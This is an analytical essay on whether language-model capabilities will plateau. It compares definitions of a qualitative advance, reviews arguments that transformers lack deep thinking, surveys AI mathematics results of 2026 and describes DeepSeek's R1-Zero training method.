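Researchers can extrapolate loss well, but it is harder to use loss as an early warning of new abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work that predicts loss on new text at up to about twenty times the training compute. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), researchers trained 30 small language models that again differed only in their random start, and tried to predict when each would learn to copy patterns from its context. A rule based on training loss predicted the order in which the models would learn this almost exactly, but gave a median warning of only 50 training steps. Watching for an internal component that the ability depends on was just as accurate and gave 975 steps of warning, or about 15% of training. This second method works only for abilities whose components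 researchers already understand.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to extrapolate from small models that all score zero. They made each question easier by an adjustable amount, either showing the model part of a worked solution or letting a stronger model influence its choice of tokens. Scores rose smoothly with more help, and more help had much the same effect as more scale, so the researchers could fit one curve to both and use it to predict how a large model would score with no help. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the score of a model with 1,000 times the compute on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while ordinary extrapolation was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median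 error from 21 points to 4.3.

Wei and colleagues' claim that emergent abilities can't be predicted from smaller models is therefore too strong. But the hinting method needs a known task with worked solutions and a family of models trained in the same way. It can't be used to anticipate gains on tasks nobody has thought to test, or gains from methods not yet invented.

A more basic problem for the forecast is that the definition picks out abilities that come from scale, which the forecast exempts. An ability that appears only because a model is bigger could therefore be both a qualitative advance and evidence for claim (c).

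The definition can also lead us to treat a superficial change as a deep one. In 2022, MMLU was one of the main examples of emergence, because models up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing and much larger ones did far better. Zhao and colleagues restarted part of a small model 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. The copies split into two groups according to whether they could answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a useful skill but hardly a new kind of intelligence.

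The scale at which an ability appears is also not fixed. In initial experiments, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse but helped one with 68 billion. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. The 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 had not, though both were more than twice its size.

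### A jump above the earlier trend

A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend would have predicted. AI Impacts, a research group, measures its size in years. If progress had been running at r units a year, and a quantity goes from y₀ in year t₀ to y₁ in year t₁, the discontinuity is

(y₁ − y₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀)

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a quantity growing by 2 units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation works with logarithms. The group counts a jump as substantial at 10 years and large at 100. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new point surprising.

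AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, applied this method to 38 technological trends. It found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large. Fourteen were both large and robust, and these came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. About 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. The group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower.

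How far an advance is ahead of the trend depends heavily on the quantity plotted. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit of weight, but they did not clearly make explosive power cheaper. The 1858 telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. The Washington Monument was more than a century ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but not notably ahead when compared only with structures standing at the time.

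How far an advance is ahead of trend also depends on the curve used for the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola that fits the earlier ships better.

In the data, the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each. The 6 trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. The sample is small and mixed, but most AI benchmarks are closer to the first group, so forecasters should treat a jump in a benchmark as weak evidence of a jump in usefulness.

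By this measure, AI's history looks smooth. The best chess programs made no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress between 1984 and 2018. Neither did AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. The transformer would also fall short, since Ho and colleagues estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 times, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A ten-year jump at the same rate would require a gain of about 20,000 times in a single step. A threshold that suits ships and bridges is far too high for a field that moves this fast, and unless the forecaster lowers it, the definition wrongly excludes the transformer.

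The method can also miss a change in the rate of progress. Land speed records, taken as a single series, contained no jump of more than ten years' progress. But shortly after the first jet-propelled car, their rate of increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year.

### A task that no earlier system could do at any budget

On a stricter definition, a gain is qualitative if the new system can do some task, at a stated success rate, that no system built by earlier methods could do, however much its developers spent. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have summarized a letter even with unlimited hardware, so this definition rightly treats a language model as a different kind of system.

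Limits like this also exist within transformers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given level of difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer models never learned to add longer numbers than they had seen in training, however wide the layer. Both limits hold whatever the scoring rule, but they apply only to transformers with too few layers, so a developer can get past them by adding more.

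The "at any budget" condition is hard to verify because nobody has tried every budget. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or training objective, and proposed trying a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, later beat chance without any such change. Anyone applying the definition in 2020 could easily have mistaken a limit of GPT-3's scale for a limit of its architecture or training objective.

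Taken literally, the definition also rules out too much. If a program can check answers, even random typing would eventually find a correct one, and a model that gets each token right half the time will find a correct 20-token answer about once in a million attempts.

Capping the compute budget solves both problems. The forecaster might require, for example, that the old method still fail with 100 times the new system's total compute, including the compute used to generate answers. Researchers could run that test at a small scale. The definition would then require a compute-equivalent gain of at least 100 on the chosen task, and would no longer depend on a claim about what is impossible.

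### A better exponent

Under the fourth definition, a gain is qualitative only if it raises the scaling exponent α. An improvement in the constant A, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale, would not count.

Judging by Gundlach and colleagues' results, the change from LSTMs to transformers would count as a qualitative advance, but the four later refinements they tested would not. Most people in the field would probably agree on both points.

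They would be less likely to agree about the Chinchilla correction. Its advantage over the earlier recipe also grows with scale, but it only changed how developers divide compute between parameters and text. The definition would also count a rise in the exponent from 0.050 to 0.051, which is too small to matter. To be usable, it needs a minimum difference.

A test based on the exponent of the pretraining curve misses some advances completely. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions made it far more useful but did not change that curve. A forecaster could use an exponent for task performance instead, but task performance curves are harder to measure and often have no simple form.

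Tests at one scale can't show whether a design improves the scaling exponent or only the constant, either. On one artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer, a 2021 design without attention, was ten times better than a transformer at learning which positions to combine. Until someone compares the two on ordinary text at several sizes, we won't know whether that advantage reflects a better exponent, a better constant or a quirk of the task.

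### A new source of improvement

Under the last definition, a gain is qualitative if performance now improves with something that made no difference to earlier systems. The standard example is learning after deployment, which Sutton says language models lack. A system that improved steadily through its own work would qualify even if it started well behind its rivals, although its advance would not show up at first in measures based on the best current score.

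Earlier language models usually needed further training for each new task, while GPT-3 could often improve after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Used this way, it beat specially trained models and set records on two question-answering tests. Wei and colleagues noted that scores like these rose smoothly with scale, so they were not necessarily emergent, but that they changed how researchers thought about and used language models. This change counts as qualitative under the new-source definition but not under the emergence definition.

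The definition also covers trivial cases. Spam filters have updated themselves for decades when users mark messages as junk, and a similar feature that improved a chatbot's work by 0.1% would satisfy the definition. It therefore needs a minimum benefit, which a developer could measure by letting one copy of a system learn on the job for three months, resetting another every night, and comparing their work. The definition must also specify which sources of improvement are already in use. Inference compute is the difficult one to classify because it was a minor source before reasoning models made it a major one.

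### Differences of degree and of kind

One possible objection to all five definitions is that a big enough difference of degree is a difference of kind. Wei and colleagues traced this idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that scientists need new concepts to understand them.

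His simplest example was the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule does not keep its orientation. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, turns inside out a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. All three molecules obey the same laws and differ only in quantities such as weight and the number of atoms. But a chemist has to treat the left- and right-handed forms of a sugar as different substances, a distinction that would be useless for ammonia.

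This argument doesn't require a sudden jump. The transitions Anderson describes are perfectly sharp only in infinitely large systems, and real systems change more gradually. So someone can accept every smooth curve that Schaeffer and colleagues drew and still think that larger models differ in kind from smaller ones.

Powered flight shows that a new kind of machine need not bring an immediate jump in performance, and that gradual improvement can later produce one. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft was plainly a new kind of machine, but it flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of that decade, and far below the 7,280 metres that a balloon had reached a century earlier. After that, aircraft mostly improved gradually. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found only one jump of more than ten years ahead of trend between 1903 and 1976, a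 19-year jump in 1956. But in 1919 the range of aircraft reached the width of the Atlantic. The speed at which a military load could cross the ocean immediately jumped 351 years ahead of its trend, because until then only ships could make the trip without stopping.

The gradual increase in aircraft range made a qualitative difference because it crossed a threshold that mattered independently of the graph, the width of the Atlantic. The cutoff that Schaeffer and colleagues used for their image networks had no such importance, and they could have moved the jump by choosing another number. The mathematics is the same in both cases. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a smooth score, a·log(s) + b, becomes a step from 0 to 1 when it is measured only by whether it exceeds a threshold τ. The argument should be about whether there is a good reason to care about τ. There is one when τ marks whether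 a program runs correctly. There might also be one when τ marks whether an AI can finish a particular job without help, if the forecaster names the job beforehand.

A qualitative gain can come entirely from scale. If a model crosses an important threshold only because its developers spent ten times as much, then claim (c) was right and the forecast of no qualitative gains was wrong.

### Which definitions work in advance

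| Definition | A case it handles well | A case it gets wrong | Can one apply it before knowing the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent ability: absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | Continuing a repeated sequence, which has a known cause inside the network | The jump on MMLU, much of which may be learning the answer format | Only for named tasks and scoring rules, and scale alone can satisfy it |
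| Discontinuity: a jump worth a stated number of years | Nuclear weapons, in energy per unit of weight | The transformer, worth about two years | Yes, with the quantity, trend and threshold fixed |
| A task no earlier system could do at any budget | Deep Blue and a language model | Word in Context, which needed only a larger model | Only with named tasks and a cap on the budget |
| A better scaling exponent | The change from LSTMs to transformers | The Chinchilla correction | Yes, with a minimum difference |
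| A new source of improvement | GPT-3's use of examples in its prompt | A self-updating spam filter | Only for sources that someone has already thought of |

Three of these criteria can be applied without hindsight. For a discontinuity, the forecaster has to specify the quantity, the shape of the earlier trend and how many years of earlier progress the jump must equal. Two or three years would be more sensible for AI than ten. For a change in scaling exponent, someone has to train the old and new methods over the same wide range of compute and find a difference larger than the measurement error. For a task beyond earlier systems, the forecaster has to name the tasks now and set a compute limit, such as 100 times the compute, up to which the old method must still fail.

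The exponent and the capped task are better tests of claim (c) than a discontinuity, because both compare methods while controlling for compute. A discontinuity in the best available score could come from a sudden rise in spending. It is evidence about methods only if the trend measures something like compute-equivalent gain, and then the forecaster also has to trust the underlying compute estimates.

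## The argument that transformers lack a kind of thinking

Many people who expect language models to stall believe that the models lack a kind of thinking and that more compute will not provide it. The argument has four premises:

1. Some valuable thinking differs in kind from the thinking that language models do well.
2. Transformers cannot do it.
3. Larger models and longer training will not supply it.
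4. Nobody will find a remedy soon.

Even if all four premises are true, transformers could still get much better at everything that doesn't require the missing kind of thinking. Taylor G. Lunt accepts all four in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), but he also thinks language models can do the kind of thinking that makes up about 90% of human thought. The premises therefore support claim (d), that there will be no human-level general AI, more strongly than claim (b), that capabilities will plateau.

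### Three accounts of what is missing

Lunt, a programmer, distinguished shallow from deep thinking. Shallow thinking covers recall, ordinary conversation and any step-by-step handling of information, including long arithmetic. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection, as when someone thinks of a good joke, a business idea or a scientific breakthrough. Lunt thought that models had improved greatly at shallow thinking but hardly at all at deep thinking. High scores on olympiad mathematics didn't impress him, since a model that has seen millions of similar problems can solve another by recall and shallow thinking. He based his view on his experience writing software with these models, and said he was guessing.

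Lunt blamed two features of the network's design. The first is that it is much wider than it is deep. GPT-3 has only 96 layers but is up to 49,152 units wide. With so much room, he argued, a model can store many partial versions of one idea. It might learn that correlation is not causation once for psychology and again for software testing, without ever learning the general rule. The second is that the network has no recurrence, so information passes through the layers in only one direction. Lunt thinks that people unconsciously explore many paths and drop the bad ones, which a one-way network can't do. He called chain of thought a hack that partly makes up for this.

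In *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (February 2025), the theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth wrote that language models "have never done anything important". By his account, they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and produced no new insight in any science, although they knew more than any person. From this he inferred that intelligence consists of several distinct functions and that models lacked some of them. He suspected that the missing ones included learning efficiently, learning continually and reorganizing what one already knows. But he thought models had discovered some of the rules behind their training text rather than only parroting it.

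In a debate with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo around the start of 2025, Thane Ruthenis said that models were bad at innovation, reliability and problems without a template, and that people gain far more than models do from spending longer on a problem. His explanation was that a model finds the stored template closest to a problem and fills in the details, while a person can build a new picture of the problem and correct it until it fits. He compared the model's approach to filling in a shape with ready-made paper cutouts instead of colouring it with a pencil. With enough cutouts the result can look almost as good, but irregular shapes need enormous collections.

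The three authors also disagree about the cause. Lunt blames the architecture, and Wyeth mainly blamed training on next-token prediction. Ruthenis thought it might be either or both. If training is the cause, a new way of training transformers could solve the problem without a new architecture.

### Whether it is a separate kind of thinking

Kokotajlo objected that steady progress could look like no progress. If GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average person at innovation, and later models were three, two and one below, an observer who counted innovations would count zero for every model. Ruthenis granted that this was possible but thought it unlikely.

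Another objection came up when Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, asked for examples of models producing new insights. One commenter described mathematical insight as a lot of trial and error. A mathematician thinks of five half-formed generalizations, rejects four, and finds that the fifth doesn't work either, but notices a useful trick along the way. A model could suggest the candidates while a person does the rejecting. If people credit only the human partner until the model can do the whole job, gradual progress will look to them like a sudden leap.

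A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that almost no humans make important discoveries either, although all human brains are built in much the same way. The difference between a system that can't make discoveries and one that can might therefore be small. Wyeth replied that the failure was more surprising in models because they know so much. He also thought, with less confidence, that models fell short of ordinary workers, since he couldn't see a model handling a project that would take a mediocre mid-level employee a week or a month.

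The most careful version of the first premise is about how a mind gets its ideas. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi calls an idea "originary" if the thinker arrived at it independently instead of copying it, even if others had it first. For example, a child mostly works out what a chair is before attaching the word to it. Tsvi thinks people learn mainly in this way and language models don't.

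This is hard to test, because a model trained on much of what people have written could have copied almost any familiar idea. One experiment that Demski cited avoids the problem by giving a city a made-up name. Researchers trained a model on the distances between that city and several known ones, and the model could then state that the city was Paris, though nobody had told it so. The inference was small and the researchers already knew the answer, but what the model did is difficult to describe as copying.

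A sceptic can also use words like "deep" and "template" to explain away any success. If a template can be any recombination of what people have written, every discovery fits one. The distinction is useful only if people can use it to predict which tasks a model will fail before testing the model on them.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

People often get the technical basis of the second premise slightly wrong. Wyeth did at first, when he argued that training a model to predict the next token made deliberation across several tokens "essentially impossible" because the model could do only a fixed amount of computing for each token.

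A commenter called hmys corrected Wyeth. Later positions can attend to earlier ones, so a vector computed at the tenth token may help predict the hundredth, and when it does, training strengthens whatever produced it. So training on next-token prediction doesn't make the network plan only one token ahead. Wyeth accepted this and said it invalidated a fairly important part of his model. He concluded that a transformer could consider a text in increasing depth as the text got longer.

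Another commenter, williawa, explained why that went too far. In a given layer, a position can read from earlier positions only the output of the layer below, so information can move to a later token only by also moving up a layer. In a network with 96 layers, no chain of computation from an input token to an output is longer than 96 layers, however long the text is. A longer text lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't allow a longer sequence of steps. Wyeth agreed with this too.

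The two corrections also apply to Lunt's best-known illustration. He asked readers to imagine solving a hard problem while losing all memory of it every ten seconds, except for one written word. This exaggerates the loss, because later positions can still read the vectors from earlier ones. But the bottleneck that worries Lunt does exist, because the model can feed the finished result of one run back into the lower layers of the next only through the token it wrote. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a single vector in GPT-3 has 12,288 numbers, or roughly 200,000 bits at common precision.

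*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer of fixed depth that answers at once, using numbers of limited precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits can solve it with the same number of layers for inputs of any length, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. Each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. TC0 includes multiplication and sorting.

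Tracking five cups in a shell game, where the task is to say where each cup ends up after a list of swaps, is probably outside TC0. If TC0 is smaller than the class NC1, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length. It becomes easy with a chain of thought, because the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap and then apply the next swap to that order.

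Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows how the limit on what a transformer can compute changes with the amount of intermediate text it generates. The two larger results assume small changes to how the network normalizes its vectors.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer of fixed depth can compute |
|---|---|
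| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

If the second premise means that transformers can't do some kind of thinking even in principle, the last row contradicts it. Assuming an ordinary computer could simulate a brain in a reasonable number of steps, some transformer with a long enough chain of thought could do whatever the brain does.

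Even without a chain of thought, a 96-layer network can solve some problems that take more than 96 steps per token, which Lunt wrote was impossible. It can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps need ten rounds and a million need twenty, so 96 layers are enough if each round takes only a few. The limit is more serious for Lunt's own example, the Collatz rule, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A model with a chain of thought can write out each step, using 111 short lines.

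These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal could choose the parameters by hand, but a developer has to find them through many small adjustments, using a limited number of examples. For most valuable work, no one can write down the correct intermediate steps. After accepting both corrections, Wyeth still doubted that long chains of reasoning would help much, because they would need a goal-directed kind of thinking that he suspected nobody knew how to train. The theorems can't settle that doubt. Lunt's position became similar when he conceded that any architecture would work at a large enough scale, since his objection is then about the resources required.

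### What more scale could supply

The third premise looks strongest for pretraining, because training a model to imitate human text does little to make it better than the people who wrote the text. Demski accepted this point in the dialogue with Tsvi, but described two ways developers had already raised the limit on a model's ability. Training on people's preferences between answers raises it from what people can write to what they can recognize as good. Training on automatically marked tasks, which produced reasoning models, needs no human example or judge.

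In the discussion of Wyeth's post, Vladimir Nesov questioned the step from "intelligence has many distinct functions" to "scale won't provide them". AI researchers design training processes, not finished minds. Natural selection produced human minds and is much simpler than they are. Similarly, one training process might produce more functions as it grows, without anyone inventing each of them.

Nesov also thought it was too early to say that scaling had failed. GPT-4 had used about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, and he expected systems costing $150 billion to use about 5×10²⁸ in 2028, more than 2,000 times as much. By February 2025, no one had trained a model with even 100 times GPT-4's compute. Wyeth had written that the race through GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 was over and that the case for continued progress had ended too, though he admitted that this may have been too strong. Nesov's argument means that the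 slow months before Wyeth's post were weak evidence against scale supplying what is missing, though it doesn't show that scale will supply it.

Lunt's point about width suggests that scale could make things worse, because a wider network has more room to memorize. But Demski noted that larger models generally learn more from each example, which is hard to explain if they mostly use the extra room to store fragments. He also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2 through slight changes to the transformer and more passes over the text. This was an improvement in method, so it doesn't contradict the third premise, but it suggests that at least one of the supposed gaps had a fairly simple remedy.

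### How far off a remedy might be

Wyeth defended the fourth premise by arguing that new abilities have usually needed new ideas, which have taken decades. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958, but such networks didn't become good at recognizing images until 2012. Lunt added the practical problem that recurrent networks are harder to train and more expensive to run, because they can't process all the positions in a text at once. Ruthenis was less pessimistic. In *A Bear Case* he guessed that few major insights remained and that finding them would take 5 to 15 years. That estimate doesn't firmly rule out a remedy by 2030.

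Demski replied to this kind of argument by pointing to ChatGPT in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, two changes of method within two years. Tsvi had already demanded a justification for extending such a pattern to creative work. A listener compared the debate to whack-a-mole, in which Demski could suggest a remedy for each known weakness but unknown ones would keep appearing. Demski answered that developers don't have to succeed every time, because they can try again after each failure. That seems right, and it shows that developers don't need a complete theory of intelligence, but it doesn't establish when they might succeed.

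### How the authors' own tests came out

A commenter asked Wyeth how he would react if a model became the main contributor to a paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics. Wyeth replied that this "would completely change my mind", provided the result was true and at least somewhat novel. In a comment on Demski's post, he added that a proof of any open conjecture would count, unless someone had constructed the conjecture for that purpose.

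The early candidates were doubtful. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write millions of programs and found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any found before. A sceptic objected that the model was one part of a search system, which couldn't simply keep running and produce more theorems. In early 2026 GPT-5.2 contributed to a result in particle physics. According to a research roundup by Anthropic (2026), the model simplified the expressions and conjectured the general formula, but people had identified the problem and where to look.

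Much stronger cases soon followed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, called it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, described ten more solutions from OpenAI, each to a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, though OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

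OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. Willison (2026) noted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that it came from an unreleased model. The theorists' blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI had written out its results in full in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In October OpenAI released several hundred results at once. Williams counted 706, while the mathematics journalist Konstantin Kakaes, in *Transformation*, his weekly column for Quanta, counted 377. Torres (2026) summarized that column in *No. 035* and reported that most of the 377 had come from a single prompt.

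On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Three days later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points of a network with the lowest total weight, in time proportional to the network's size. Whether such a method existed had been an open question for decades. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

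The spanning tree paper meets Wyeth's test almost exactly, 21 months after his post. The model came up with the main ideas, people verified, simplified and explained them, and specialists had cared about the problem long before any model existed. In June 2025 RAND, a policy research organisation, published a commentary titled *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*, but in mathematics that argument was largely over less than a year and a half later.

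The two most famous results are less clear tests of what a model can do alone. The Navier–Stokes result built on a long programme of human research, and Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on a rival proof with Alpöge, disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves. Alpöge guided Claude through months of work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in a simpler setting and then steered it to one where he might combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end.

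The Riemann proof, however, is the best evidence of depth. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao had said that mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. He later speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which fits what Lunt meant by a useful new connection. It may take years to find out whether the proof also contains new concepts, because a readable version would run to more than 250,000 pages.

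The table sets out how several other predictions and tests stood in December 2026.

| Author | Prediction or test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lunt | By the end of 2027, AI still produces no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Already wrong, if mathematics counts |
| Lunt | By the end of 2027, people broadly accept that language models are levelling off | Unlikely, with a year left |
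| Lunt | By the end of 2027, AI stays on task much longer without supervision | Already right |
| Ruthenis | Reports of AI innovating by itself turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| Ruthenis | Longer chains of thought probably won't lead to AI solving mathematics | Mathematics isn't solved, but progress has been far faster than he expected |
| Ruthenis | AI inventing a new field of science would change his mind | Has not happened |

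Ruthenis had proposed another test, which the 2026 results don't clearly pass. He said he would change his view if models could solve increasingly hard research problems by working for longer, with little extra human attention, and if working for longer helped much more than running many copies. He added the last condition because picking the most common of thousands of answers didn't look to him like real thinking. The Navier–Stokes run used about 10,000 agents for up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work, but no single line of thought can have lasted more than 88 hours. If the agents built on one another's work, the run was more than repeated guessing, but it still relied heavily on the parallel computing that Ruthenis wanted to discount.

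It also suggests that Lunt mistook a limit on one run of the network for a limit on the whole system. He thought that deep thinking needs a mind that can explore many paths in parallel and abandon the bad ones, and that a one-way network can't do this. But thousands of one-way networks can do it together, using text to record their progress and a proof checker to reject mistakes. Laboratories publish little about their newest designs, however, so some of these models may contain changes that Lunt would count as a new architecture, in which case they would not be evidence against his argument.

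### The gap between tasks that a computer can check and the rest

A computer can check proofs and programs, but not most other work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but their observation is the basis for the best remaining version of the argument, which is that transformers can think deeply where they get reliable feedback on whether they succeeded, and will progress much more slowly elsewhere.

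Ruthenis had made a similar claim in *A Bear Case*, predicting that reinforcement learning would not generalize meaningfully beyond tasks that are easy to verify. Williams raised the same possibility after the Riemann proof, imagining models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

A checker supplies the reward for reinforcement learning during training, and when the model is answering, it lets a model that rarely succeeds become reliable by making many attempts. If a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the checker can identify the correct proof. A model that has one good business idea in a thousand gains much less from 5,000 attempts, because someone still has to recognize the good ones.

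This account fits the evidence of 2026 better than Lunt's does. If the number of layers or the lack of recurrence were the obstacle, models should have failed at hard mathematics as well as at open-ended work. Instead, their success seems to track the quality of the feedback. Feedback comes from training and tools, so this pattern gives little reason to think that transformers themselves are the problem.

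In January 2026, researchers reported that a simple method using a language model had beaten the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. That August, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote that it would have expected this technology to speed up overall progress significantly, and that it didn't know why this hadn't happened. Part of the explanation may be how much researchers spend on running the models, which is one of the candidates METR lists.

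The most useful measurement of less checkable work is the Remote Labor Index. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the measure and reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

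A sceptic can point out that the best agent still failed on nearly six projects in ten in the same month that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. A person who could prove the hypothesis would rarely have so much trouble with those projects. This uneven pattern, which Wyeth and Ruthenis described, supports Wyeth's less confident claim that models fall short of ordinary workers.

But the score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and the odds of success rose about 27-fold, from roughly 1 to 39 to 7 to 10. No proof checker can grade these projects, so either reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has helped with other work, or developers have found other ways to train models for that work. Either possibility counts against Ruthenis's prediction, although the second would not contradict his narrower point about generalization.

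The index doesn't test whether an agent can decide what is worth doing, the most open-ended part of intellectual work, because each project comes with a client's brief. The famous mathematical results don't test this either, since people had already posed those problems, in one case 167 years earlier. Ruthenis made choosing good ideas central to his case, and argued that even in mathematics a computer can't easily check whether a line of research is promising. Little of the evidence from 2026 bears on whether transformers can choose good ideas. If that ability is the missing kind of thinking, transformers could complete almost every project on the index and still lack it.

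## Whether reasoning models were a qualitative advance

Reasoning models still use the transformer, but developers train and use them differently, which makes them a hard case for every definition of a qualitative advance. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. OpenAI attributed these results to large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but kept most of the details secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method for training a reasoning model.

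### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called R1 and a simpler one, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a transformer with 671 billion parameters that had only been through pretraining, and repeated four steps:

1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer and writes 16 separate attempts, each a chain of thought followed by an answer.
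2. A program marks the attempts. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. It also rewards the right format, but nobody marks the reasoning itself.
3. The program compares each attempt's reward, rᵢ, with the rewards of the whole group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. It changes the parameters to make attempts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable, and limits how far the model can drift in one go.

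Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the wrong ones score 0. The right attempts then get an A of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. The starting model must therefore succeed occasionally for this training to work, which is one reason to doubt that it can create abilities from nothing.

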